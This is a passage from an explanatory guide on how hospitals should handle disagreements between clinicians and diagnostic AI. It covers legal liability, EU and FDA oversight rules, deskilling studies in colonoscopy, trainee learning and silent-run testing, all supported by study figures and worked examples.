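The real display added that the recommendation came from the outcomes of 100 similar patients. That sounds like more evidence than it is, because the model divides those patients among twelve treatments. If ten of them received the recommended plan and one died, the estimated risk is 10%, and one more death would double it. The patients who received a vasopressor may also have already been sicker. Margaret Kim's blood test results, including her kidney function and her lactate (a sign of poor circulation), had not come back, so the model had to find similar patients without using them. A better display would give the single recommendation, the number of similar patients who received it, and a list of the missing results.

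## Handling disagreement and responsibility for the decision

Clinicians and the AI will sometimes disagree however well a hospital chooses its display, so staff need to know in advance what to do. A disagreement is also information about the case, so a clinician's usual accuracy is a poor guide to how sure she should be once the AI has contradicted her. In the first 1,000-case example, the clinician was right 80% of the time overall. She was right in 740 of the 780 cases where the AI agreed with her (95%), but in only 60 of the 220 where it didn't (27%).

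### What to do when they differ

Take the emergency doctor alone at night with the chest X-ray. She has read the film as normal, and the tool has drawn a box around a shadow in the upper left lung, with a probability of 0.8. She could work through five steps:

1. Check that she and the tool had the same information. The tool saw only tonight's film. If an X-ray from four years ago shows the same shadow, a growing tumour is unlikely and the disagreement may be over.
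2. Find the exact point where they part. She may have seen the shadow and taken it for a rib crossing a blood vessel, or she may not have noticed it. If she didn't notice it, her "normal" was never a judgment about the shadow, and she should look at it afresh.
3. Compare their records on cases like this one. The useful figure is how often a nodule turned up on past films that the tool marked and a doctor had called normal.
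4. Decide now, order another test, or ask a third reader, depending on the harm each mistake would do and how long the patient can wait.
5. Record the decision and a one-line reason for it.

The first two steps take a minute and can end the disagreement without a test. The third depends on the hospital having already put the tool's record on the screen, because a doctor can't work it out in the middle of a shift.

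The fourth step is separate from the third because the decision shouldn't always follow the reading that is more likely to be right. Suppose one such mark in eleven turns out to be cancer, roughly the yield of the safety-net alerts in German breast screening. The doctor is then probably right that the film is normal. But if she would order a CT for any shadow with more than a 5% chance of being cancer, she should order one here, because the chance is 9%.

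A third reader should study the film before seeing the doctor's or the AI's answer, or she may anchor on one of them. It also helps if she is likely to make different mistakes from the first doctor. Another emergency doctor might overlook the same shadow, so the radiologist who arrives in the morning is a better choice. When a patient could deteriorate within minutes, there is no time for a third reader, and the safer choice is often one the doctor can reverse, such as starting a drug she can stop.

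The written reasons are useful beyond the individual patient. In the heart-sound experiment, few participants noticed that the AI was failing, and many began to doubt themselves instead. Someone who reads all of a department's disagreements with the tool can see that its advice has started to conflict with everyone's judgment.

### Disagreements over 854 heart scans

*Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* (Mahdavi, White and colleagues, 2026) examines how often cardiologists and EchoGo Pro, a commercial AI tool, differed in reading stress echocardiograms. These are ultrasound scans of the heart at rest and then under stress from exercise or a drug. If part of the heart wall moves poorly under stress, a narrowed coronary artery may be limiting its blood supply. The study covered 854 patients in PROTEUS, a randomized UK trial, all of them in the group whose clinicians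 received the AI's report.

| Cardiologist's reading | AI: high risk | AI: low risk | AI rejected the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 77 | 38 |
| Negative | 36 | 474 | 181 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The published agreement rate is 60%, but this counts the 222 scans that the AI rejected for poor image quality as disagreements. Both gave a clear answer in 625 cases, agreeing on 512 (82%) and differing on 113 (18%).

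Even the 82% figure overstates how well the cardiologists and the AI agreed, because most patients had a negative result from both. Two readers who assigned the same numbers of positives at random would agree about 74% of the time. Of the 115 patients whom the cardiologists called positive and the AI could assess, the AI rated 77 as low risk. Disagreement might have been even more common if the cardiologists had not received the AI's report, since some may have changed their reading to match it.

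In some of the 113 disagreements, the cardiologists and the AI may both have been right, because they were answering different questions. The cardiologists reported whether stress made part of the heart wall move abnormally, while the AI estimated whether an artery was at least 70% blocked. A patient with a moderate narrowing could be positive on the first question and low risk on the second. This is why the procedure is to establish exactly what the two disagree about before judging which is more reliable.

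The trial data compare the two readings with each other, not with a confirmed diagnosis, so we can't use them to determine which reader was right. Calling a patient positive whenever either reader did would have raised the number of positives from 153 to 189, but we don't know from these data how many of the extra 36 had the disease.

The AI and the cardiologists disagreed more often about complicated patients, differing on 28% of those who already had coronary disease and 16% of those who did not. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that this is because the AI works only from images, while a cardiologist also considers the patient's medical history. If so, the first step of the procedure would settle many of these cases. But a cardiologist who knows that a patient has heart disease may also be too ready to see it on the scan.

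Mahdavi and colleagues also asked 61 UK consultant cardiologists what they would do if an AI tool contradicted them. Most often, they said they would order more tests. Others would ask a colleague or go back through the patient's records, and a few would do nothing. On average, they wanted to be 69% sure before ignoring the AI when they had diagnosed coronary disease and the AI had not, and 65% sure when the AI had diagnosed it and they had not. Those with more confidence in AI wanted to be more certain in the first situation.

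The paper takes these answers as a sign that cardiologists look for confirmation and don't simply defer. That may be too generous, because what clinicians say about AI advice doesn't always match how they use it, as the radiologists in Gaube's study showed.

More testing also costs money. UK hospitals do about 61,000 of these scans a year. If the AI alone suspected disease in the same proportion of them as in the trial, investigating all of those patients would mean about 2,600 further investigations. These would cost about £6 million, using Mahdavi and colleagues' figure for the cost of an unnecessary investigation. A hospital should therefore decide which disagreements warrant a test, instead of leaving the decision to whoever is most worried.

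### Deferring, scrutinizing or collaborating

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu propose that the physician's role should depend on how her performance compares with the AI's. She would defer to the AI on tasks where it is clearly better, scrutinize its output where she is better, and collaborate with it where neither has a clear lead.

The proposal avoids a single rule for every tool, but it depends on measuring performance in the right cases. Overall accuracy won't do, because the choice matters only when the two differ. The invented examples from earlier sections show how much the answer can vary:

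| Cases | Clinician right when they differ | AI right when they differ |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 cases, first AI | 27% | 73% |
| All 1,000 cases, stronger AI | 8% | 92% |
| Cases in which the AI is unsure | 60% | 40% |
| Patients over 85 | 83% | 17% |

A clinician would do well to defer to the stronger AI unless she has information it lacks, and to scrutinize the first AI's advice about patients over 85. If a single tool's record varies this much between patients, she should defer to it for some and scrutinize its advice for others, even on the same day. She can't be expected to notice this variation herself, so the hospital has to tell her which approach to use for which patients.

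A physician who always follows the AI on some task still signs the decision, and she may have to explain it to a patient when all she can say is that the software is usually right. If a hospital wants its staff to defer to the AI, it should say so in writing and accept responsibility for that instruction.

### Whether disagreement has value of its own

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) argues that hospitals shouldn't treat every disagreement as a problem to remove. The paper criticises three general rules: defer to the AI, let the human overrule it, or send the case to a second physician.

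Its main example is a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, a history of bleeding from the gut and chronic kidney disease. A hypothetical AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr. Parker, an experienced doctor, would rather give no treatment and watch the patient closely. The patient is stable and afraid of bleeding, which Dr. Parker knows from talking to them but the AI doesn't know. Guidelines leave the choice open.

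Pozzi and colleagues argue that Dr. Parker would discard what she has learned at the bedside if she deferred to the AI, and what the AI has learned from similar patients if she overruled it. A second physician might take too long to arrive, or might recommend a third treatment and leave the decision less settled. But if Dr. Parker treats the disagreement as a reason to reconsider, she might choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the AI had proposed.

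The paper also explains that the physician and the AI may disagree because they have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or value the possible outcomes differently. Here, both recommendations are cautious, because full treatment guards against another clot and watchful waiting guards against a bleed.

This distinction is the most useful part of the argument because each source of disagreement calls for a different response. More information can settle a difference over evidence, and past results can help with a difference over weight. Neither will settle how a patient should trade the risk of a clot against the risk of a bleed, so the clinician should ask the patient. Pozzi and colleagues similarly argue that Dr. Parker has a duty to tell the patient about the clot and to be open about the choice.

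The compromise is a less convincing example to follow. A plan halfway between two others can combine their drawbacks. A short course of blood thinners, for example, might cause a bleed without preventing a clot. Dr. Parker needs a reason to think the short course is better for this patient, beyond its being in the middle.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can handle every kind of disagreement. This is a good objection to a protocol that sets in advance whether the clinician's or the AI's judgment prevails. It is a weaker objection to one whose first step is to find out why the two disagree, since Pozzi and colleagues' own argument requires somebody to do that.

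Agreement can also mislead. In the first 1,000-case example, the clinician and the AI were both wrong in 40 of the 780 cases where they agreed, and a procedure that starts only when they disagree would never examine those cases.

Overruling a correct AI can do harm as well, though Pozzi and colleagues say that researchers have hardly studied this in medicine. Their example is a 2015 roller-coaster crash at Alton Towers, which seriously injured five people after a member of staff overrode a computerised safety system. There is some experimental evidence from medicine. In Bentegeac's nephrology study, for example, participants passed over correct suggestions.

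### What regulators ask of the display

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes much diagnostic software. Pozzi and colleagues quote its requirement that overseers be able "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the high-risk AI system". Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and the system's design must let them understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias.

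These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Pozzi and colleagues object that rules like this give people the power to overrule an AI without saying when they should use it. Hospitals could set their own procedure for that. For a display policy, the harder case is an AI that influences care without showing its answer, for instance by deciding how many radiologists read a scan. A clinician can't override an output she doesn't know about, so the hospital should name someone else who can override it.

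US guidance approaches the question through the definition of a medical device. Under a 2016 law, decision support software is not a device, and so is exempt from the FDA's device rules, if it meets four criteria. Software that analyses medical images doesn't meet the first, so the chest X-ray tool and the heart-scan tool are devices however clear their explanations are. For software that works from a patient's record, the most important criterion is the fourth, which says clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

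The FDA reissued its guidance on these criteria on 29 January 2026. It recommends that developers meet the fourth by stating which patients the software is for and what data it needs, and by describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also show any missing or unexpected data for the individual patient, such as Margaret Kim's outstanding blood tests.

The FDA thinks software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. A program that predicts heart attacks and similar events over the long term may therefore fall outside device rules, but one that predicts them for the next 24 hours does not. The 2026 version is looser than the 2022 one in other ways. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) notes that the FDA now tolerates software that offers a single recommendation when only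 one is clinically appropriate, and asks for less detail about how the software works.

The guidance is not binding, and it covers what developers need to provide, not what hospitals need to show. It also assumes that reviewing the basis of advice will protect clinicians, which the experiment with medical students in China gives reason to doubt.

### How mock jurors judge a doctor who rejected the advice

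Clinicians also worry about how a court would view a disagreement with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against a radiologist. The radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain in one case and an abnormality in the chest in the other. Some participants heard nothing about AI, while others heard that an AI had either missed the problem too or found it.

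Participants acting as jurors were more likely to side with the patient when the AI had found what the radiologist missed, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. When the AI had missed it too, they were no less likely to side with the patient than when the radiologist had worked without AI.

Telling participants the AI's error rates made them less likely to side with the patient. These included the false discovery rate, the share of the AI's positive results that are wrong. For the nodule detector in the first section, this rate would be 84% (98 of 116 marks). A juror who knows that has less reason to think a doctor careless for dismissing a mark. A hospital that records how its tool performs on similar cases, and shows clinicians the results, will also have those results if a case reaches court.

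The order of reading may also affect how jurors judge a radiologist. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, which left the patient with permanent brain damage. In one version, the AI flagged the scan first, and the radiologist then read it and called it normal. In the other, the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. AJMC (2026), a US managed-care journal, reports that jurors may be more sympathetic to a radiologist who reads the scan twice.

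This gives doctors a legal reason to prefer a clinician-first procedure, but jurors' sympathy doesn't show that patients do better, since the patient suffered the same injury in both versions. A separate article in AJMC (2026) cautions that the experiment can't predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether a double reading would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem. Michael Bernstein, who worked on both experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that people's views of AI are changing quickly along with the technology.

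If doctors come to believe that rejecting correct advice puts them in the worst position, some will stop rejecting advice. With the nodule detector, a doctor who ordered a CT for every mark would scan 116 of every 1,000 patients, and 98 of those 116 would not have a nodule. She would be safer in court, but those 98 patients would have had needless radiation and worry.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these tools, arguing that the companies that make them are best placed to evaluate them.

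That is reasonable for the tool's own accuracy. But a developer can't know how often the tool misleads the staff of a particular hospital, or for which patients. The hospital can find this out, and it chooses what the staff see. If it has good evidence that its display causes errors, it would be unfair to hold the clinician solely responsible for them.

### Withholding advice and showing advice that misleads

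With selective display, a hospital may have a correct warning that it chose not to show the clinician. Many people would say that it has no right to withhold the warning, because the clinician answers for the decision and should have everything that might bear on it, as the patient would want. The mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for dismissing a correct warning. They did not consider a hospital that had hidden one, but they would probably have been no kinder to it.

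If a hospital has tested AI advice and found that it makes decisions worse, the hospital would be knowingly harming patients by showing it. Medicine already accepts this reasoning for other kinds of information. When a blood sample is damaged in transit, broken cells release potassium and the level looks dangerously high. Laboratories often withhold such a result, tell the doctor why, and ask for another sample.

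In the earlier example of patients over 85, showing the advice for 100 patients corrected three errors and caused 15. If the hospital withholds the advice, six patients get a wrong answer while the correct one is on file. Their lawyers can find it, even though showing it would have helped only three of them. If the hospital shows the advice, 15 patients get a wrong answer that the clinician would have avoided alone. Unless the clinician recorded an answer before seeing the advice, nobody can identify those 15 patients, and each case looks like an ordinary mistake by a doctor. Fear of lawsuits therefore pushes hospitals towards showing all advice, even when that harms more people.

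As a compromise, the screen could show the advice with a warning that the tool is unreliable for patients over 85. In 30 of these cases only the clinician is right, and in 6 only the AI is, so the advice helps only if the correction rate is more than five times the misled rate. If clinicians still followed the good advice often enough to keep the correction rate at 50%, the warning would have to cut the misled rate from 50% to below 10%. A hospital can test whether its warning does this, and until it has, the warning protects the hospital more than the patient.

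A hospital can more easily defend withholding AI advice if, like the laboratory, it writes the rule down before applying it, bases it on decisions by its own clinicians, and tells them which patients it covers. The rule also needs an exception for findings so dangerous that even an unreliable warning justifies a test. A hospital that hides advice because the alerts annoy people, or because it has never checked whether they help, does not have this defence.

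For patients outside that exception, the hospital can avoid most of the difficulty by not running the tool until their diagnoses are confirmed. Nobody then has a warning that could have helped, and the hospital still learns whether the tool has become good enough to use. Patients who would have benefited still go without the advice, so the hospital should repeat the test whenever the tool changes and drop the rule once the advice does more good than harm.

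## Adjusting for experience and protecting skill

The calculations so far have mostly used one correction rate and one misled rate for everyone who sees the advice. But a trainee, a specialist and an emergency doctor reading X-rays at night may respond quite differently to the same advice. A doctor who uses the tool for months may also learn from it or stop examining cases independently.

### Who gains from the advice

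Suppose a trainee and a specialist both use the first AI from the section on measurement, which gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. The other figures are invented.

| | Trainee | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the AI | 700 | 910 |
| Only the AI right | 240 | 60 |
| Only the clinician right | 40 | 70 |
| Correction rate | 60% | 40% |
| Misled rate | 50% | 20% |
| Gain from showing the advice | +124 | +10 |

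The trainee is much easier to mislead than the specialist, but she gains twelve times as much from the advice because she has more errors to correct and fewer right answers to lose. She also catches fewer of the AI's errors. In the 100 cases that the AI gets wrong, she is wrong in 80 after seeing its advice, while the specialist is wrong in 44. So the trainee, who gains more from the advice, also has a greater need for a colleague to catch its errors.

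In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested 106 radiologists and 117 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, using a design similar to their 2021 X-ray experiment. They again labelled each suggested diagnosis as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist, but this time every suggestion was right. On half of the eight X-rays, arrows also pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis.

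Arrows improved the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7%. The radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could have been chance, and they had less room to improve. Non-radiologists who saw arrows and believed the advice came from an AI got 86.8% right, close to the 88.0% for radiologists who saw no arrows and believed a colleague had written the advice. Radiologists who saw arrows and believed the advice came from an AI got 94.6% right.

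However, Gaube and colleagues included only correct advice because they wanted to test an ideal tool. Participants answered by agreeing or disagreeing with the suggested diagnosis, so anyone who always agreed would have scored 100% without looking at an X-ray. The arrows may have helped physicians to see the abnormality, or only made them more willing to agree. In a 2021 study, wrong advice had misled many of the non-radiologists.

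AI explanations may do complete beginners more harm than good. Solan (2026), in *Study*, describes a randomized trial in which misleading explanations significantly lowered junior medical students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it.

The analysis of 52 clinical studies mentioned earlier found larger gains for junior clinicians, but studies of colonoscopy show that this is not a rule. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by drawing a box around anything suspicious. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway. Those who had done 1,000 colonoscopies or fewer found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before they had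 the AI and in 39.5% while using it. For the more experienced endoscopists, the figures were 28.3% before and 26.7% with the AI.

A Danish trial of the same product, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, reported the opposite pattern. Experts found at least one adenoma, the type of polyp that most often leads to cancer, in 59.9% of patients with AI and 47.3% without it, while non-experts did not improve significantly. But the gain across all endoscopists (12.5 percentage points) was almost the same as the experts' gain (12.6), so the non-experts may have improved about as much but done too few procedures for the gain to be statistically significant. Small numbers also limit *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, where less experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 42% of patients with AI and 27% without it, a difference that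 was not statistically significant.

A hospital should therefore base its display policy on how well each clinician performs the specific task, with and without the advice, rather than on job title or years of service. A senior emergency physician may be close to a beginner at finding a nodule behind the collarbone, and an endoscopist who has done thousands of procedures may still miss flat polyps.

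### Unaided detection after AI arrived

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill at four Polish endoscopy centres. The centres began using AI in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same endoscopists continued to do many procedures without AI. The researchers compared those procedures with the ones from the three months before the AI was introduced. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after that, when the endoscopists were still getting used to it.

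The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found an adenoma or cancer in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

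The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because the centres also got busier and their patients changed. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, and the researchers left out another 400. Rosenbluth points out in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that doctors who do about twice as many procedures may pay less attention to each one. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The result held up after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

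Not every measure got worse. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies, and the endoscopists found cancer in 0.8% of patients before and 1.2% after. Advanced adenomas and cancers are rare enough that a real decline could have gone unnoticed. The clearest change was in how many patients had any adenoma found.

If AI was the cause, the endoscopists probably changed how they looked for polyps rather than losing the ability to recognise them, since three months is very little time to forget a skill built up over decades. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is on. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), take this to mean that endoscopists wait for the AI's box to appear.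 That habit could carry over to colonoscopies done without AI.

The Norwegian study supports this reading. After the endoscopists had used the AI for at least several months, the researchers took it away and measured unaided detection again. The share of patients in whom the less experienced group found polyps of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% at the start to 36.3%, while the experienced group's share fell from 28.3% to 27.2%. After adjustment, neither change was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals for both groups excluded a fall in the odds of detection as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that endoscopists may do worse without AI while they are still using it for other patients, and recover once they stop using it altogether.

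Their study also has weaknesses. Three of the seven less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase, and anyone learning colonoscopy should improve over two years with or without AI. The study also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones. Such a decline would be consistent with the Polish results, where the number of advanced adenomas held steady.

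In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń and colleagues call their work "hypothesis-generating" and ask for proper trials. They point out that if the effect is real, it may have inflated earlier estimates of what AI adds. A trial that switches the AI on and off for the same doctors compares their work with the AI to their work without it, which earlier use of the AI may already have made worse.

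Some of the skills at risk may not be worth protecting. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that new technology has often made old skills obsolete without harm. The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad replied that AI is different because its performance changes as the world around it changes, so people have to keep supervising it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying on AI too much. A hospital needs to preserve only the skills its staff would use to notice that the tool is wrong or to carry on without it.

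### Learning from the tool

A trainee has less skill to lose, but she may never acquire it if the AI does the difficult part for her. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments that tested this at a Chinese teaching hospital. The participants were master's students in medical sciences who had never learned to read scans. After an hour's lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, each student judged whether the nodules on 30 chest CT scans were cancer. Surgery had confirmed that half were. The AI, which marked each nodule and estimated the probability of cancer, was right on 83% of these scans.

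The first experiment split 336 students into four equal groups. Students who never saw the AI's output got 68% right, those who saw it only in the workshop got 71%, those who saw it only while judging the 30 scans got 75%, and those who saw it at both stages got 81%. Students who had the AI only while judging the scans were more accurate overall and gave fewer false alarms, but their rate of missed cancers was 9 percentage points higher and they were more hesitant to follow the AI when it was right. Only the students who had it at both stages reduced both missed cancers and false alarms.

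When these novices saw AI advice, they rejected it in about two-thirds of the cases where it was wrong, whether or not they had trained with it. This result comes from only five of the 30 scans, and the AI's mistakes on those may have been easy to spot.

In the second experiment, 240 new students all judged the last 15 scans without the AI. Those who had never seen the AI got 78% right, and those who had seen only its marked nodules and probabilities in the workshop got 82%. Those who had used the AI on the first 15 scans got 88%. They seem to have treated its estimates as an answer key, which worked because the estimates were mostly right. But they took the unaided test straight after using the AI, so the result doesn't show whether the learning lasts.

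He and colleagues also asked whether the students made the same mistakes. This matters because a hospital often gets a second opinion on a suspicious scan, and a third if the first two differ. If three people are each right 68% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 76% of the time. The vote adds less as their errors coincide more often. The researchers simulated such votes by drawing students at random.

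| AI input in the first experiment | One student | Majority of three | Majority if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| Workshop only | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| Scans only | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| Both | 81% | 89% | 91% |

Students who used the AI while judging the scans shared fewer errors, so their votes came close to the ideal. This is surprising because one would expect people who see the same advice to make the same mistakes. Students who saw the AI only in the workshop became individually more accurate, but their errors overlapped slightly more than those of students who never saw it. In the second experiment, using the AI on earlier scans also reduced the overlap in later unaided errors, but seeing it in the workshop did not.

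The difference between the first two rows is small, and the thousands of simulated votes all come from the same students and 30 scans. An AI with more errors than the five in this test could also lead a whole department to make the same mistakes. Before a hospital relies on second opinions to catch a tool's errors, it should check whether its own readers still disagree on the cases the tool gets wrong.

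In both experiments the AI gave students its answer. Fan and colleagues compared that with an AI that asks questions, in a preprint that Bihorac describes. Fourth-year medical students in China worked through difficult cases. Some could ask an AI for the answer, some had an AI that only prompted them to explain their thinking, and others had no AI. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, all the students tried one hard case. Among those who had started with reasoning prompts alone, 24.6% diagnosed it correctly, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had worked without AI.

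The result for students who worked alone doesn't support the idea that trainees learn best without AI. But the comparison depends on a single case, and the researchers analysed only 389 of the 496 randomized students. If weaker students dropped out of one group more often than the others, that group would look better than it was. Even with 130 students in each group, the gap between 14.4% and 9% could easily be chance, and the gap between 24.6% and 14.4% would only just be distinguishable from chance.

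There is even less evidence on what trainees can do months later. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that endoscopists who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but their study was retrospective and included only six people. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a survey that followed 372 senior students for a year, but the survey relied on students' own reports of their critical thinking.

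### What each remedy costs

The usual proposal is to schedule some work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend doing this in routine care or in simulation, and want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. In routine care, working without AI can put current patients at risk. Suppose a less experienced endoscopist does 500 colonoscopies a year and switches the AI off for 50 of them. At the Norwegian rates, about four of those 50 patients would go home with a polyp that she would have found with the AI. If the AI broke down for 25 procedures a year and her unaided detection had fallen by six percentage points, the decline would lead her to miss polyps in one or two patients. Unaided practice on real patients is therefore hard to justify solely as preparation for breakdowns. Patients lose nothing from such practice if their endoscopist gains nothing from the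 AI, as in the experienced Norwegian group.

Having clinicians work without AI part of the time may not protect their skill. In the Polish study, the endoscopists did nearly half of their procedures without AI after it arrived, and their unaided detection still fell. Either AI did not cause the decline, or this much unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

Past cases with confirmed diagnoses are a safer way to practise. A doctor who reads 20 old X-rays a month without AI, at three minutes each, spends an hour and puts no patient at risk. When a decision can wait, she can also record her own answer before seeing the AI's advice, so she practises on each of these cases and the patient still benefits from the tool. This added about a minute per case in Everett's trial, and it isn't possible during a colonoscopy.

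A tutor that questions before it answers suits teaching sessions better than a busy ward. Nobody has measured how much time it adds, but even an ordinary chatbot can slow students down. In a trial by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, medical students using a language model were more accurate than those using conventional resources, but averaged 505 seconds per case instead of 287. A human teacher is still needed for the hardest material. In *ChatGPT Versus Expert Feedback on Clinical Reasoning Questions*, Çiçek, Ülker and colleagues found that 129 first-year students did about equally well with feedback from AI and from experts, except on complicated cases, where expert feedback was better. If a trainee uses a questioning tutor on a current patient, the software should still show a dangerous finding immediately.

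Feedback on outcomes puts no current patient at risk, but somebody has to trace each diagnosis and send it back to the person who made the decision. It would also give clinicians a chance to learn, which they don't get in most experiments. However, outcomes reveal some errors much more easily than others. After a colonoscopy, the pathologist tells the endoscopist whether the polyp she removed was an adenoma, but nobody tells her about one she missed. A department could run the AI on recordings of unaided procedures and show her what the AI marked. The department would then have to call back any patient whose recording showed a polyp she had left behind.

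Display rules based on measured performance can give each clinician only the advice that helps her, but getting enough data is difficult. A test of 100 cases at three minutes each takes five hours per clinician. At the rates in the first 1,000-case example, the clinician would be right and the AI wrong in only about six of those cases. If the advice misled her in two of the six, her true misled rate could be anywhere from 4% to 78%. Pooling the results of 20 trainees gives about 120 such cases, enough for a usable estimate for trainees as a group. A hospital should therefore set its rules for groups doing a particular task, and adjust them for an individual only as her results build up.

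| Remedy | Cost in time | Errors on current patients |
|---|---|---|
| Some patients without AI | Little or none | About 4 missed polyps per 50 procedures for less experienced endoscopists |
| Past cases without AI | About an hour a month | None |
| Recording an answer first | About a minute per case | Few, if the decision can wait |
| Tutor that questions first | Unmeasured, probably minutes per case | None on past cases |
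| Feedback on outcomes | Staff time to trace each diagnosis | None |
| Rules based on measured performance | About five hours of testing per clinician | Some, if a rule based on too few cases hides good advice |

Hiding the AI's advice from a trainee so that she learns to manage without it would lead to the most wrong answers. In the example at the start of this section, 124 more patients in every 1,000 would get a wrong answer unless a supervisor read every case. She can instead record her own answer, see the advice, and take any remaining disagreement to a supervisor, who also checks a sample of the cases where she and the AI agree. The specialist gains only 10 correct decisions per 1,000 from the advice, so the hospital could show it to her only when it contradicts her. The emergency doctor alone at night has no supervisor to ask, so she should see the AI's advice as soon as she has looked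 at the film, and the radiologist should read the film again in the morning.

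## Testing the joint system in clinics and monitoring it

Giving the trainee, the specialist and the emergency doctor different displays is a reasonable plan, but it rests on experiments in other hospitals and on invented rates. A hospital can test the plan in four stages. First, it runs the AI silently on its own patients. Second, it has its clinicians work through simulated cases with right and wrong advice. Third, it randomizes them to different display policies in real care. Fourth, it monitors the policy it adopts. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out a similar sequence for software that helps choose heart-rhythm drugs, with two rounds of tests on past data before the silent run.

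Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, cite an analysis of 521 FDA-authorized AI devices, only 22 of which had been validated in randomized trials.

### Running the AI without showing it

In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the software processes each new patient's data and stores its answer where no clinician can see it. Clinicians decide as usual, and staff compare the two sets of answers once they know the diagnoses.

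This supplies half of the gain formula. Staff can count the cases that only the AI got right and those that only the clinician got right, both overall and for groups such as patients over 85. With 20 of the first kind and 60 of the second in 1,000 cases, for example, the advice would help only if the correction rate were more than three times the misled rate. The hospital can learn this without exposing anyone to bad advice, but it still doesn't know the two rates because nobody has responded to the advice yet.

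A silent run also exposes faults that don't appear in clean test data. A blood result may reach the software an hour after the doctor has decided, or a new scanner may produce images unlike any the model was trained on. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* recommends adding difficult inputs at this stage, such as images distorted by metal implants.

The NHS evaluation in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* began with the AI's outputs hidden. Staff reviewed them afterwards and used them to configure the tool. They used anonymised data, which protects privacy but can make it hard to trace a patient whose cancer only the AI detected. A hospital should decide before the run how to handle such findings. For example, a radiologist outside the study could check the dangerous ones as soon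 as the treating clinician has signed her report. Her unaided decision is on record by then, so comparing it with the AI's output is still valid.

When the clinician and the AI both call a patient normal, it is harder to check whether they were right, because these patients rarely have further tests. A tumour that both missed may stay hidden for a year. Staff need to follow up a random sample of these patients, or they will count some shared errors as correct decisions.

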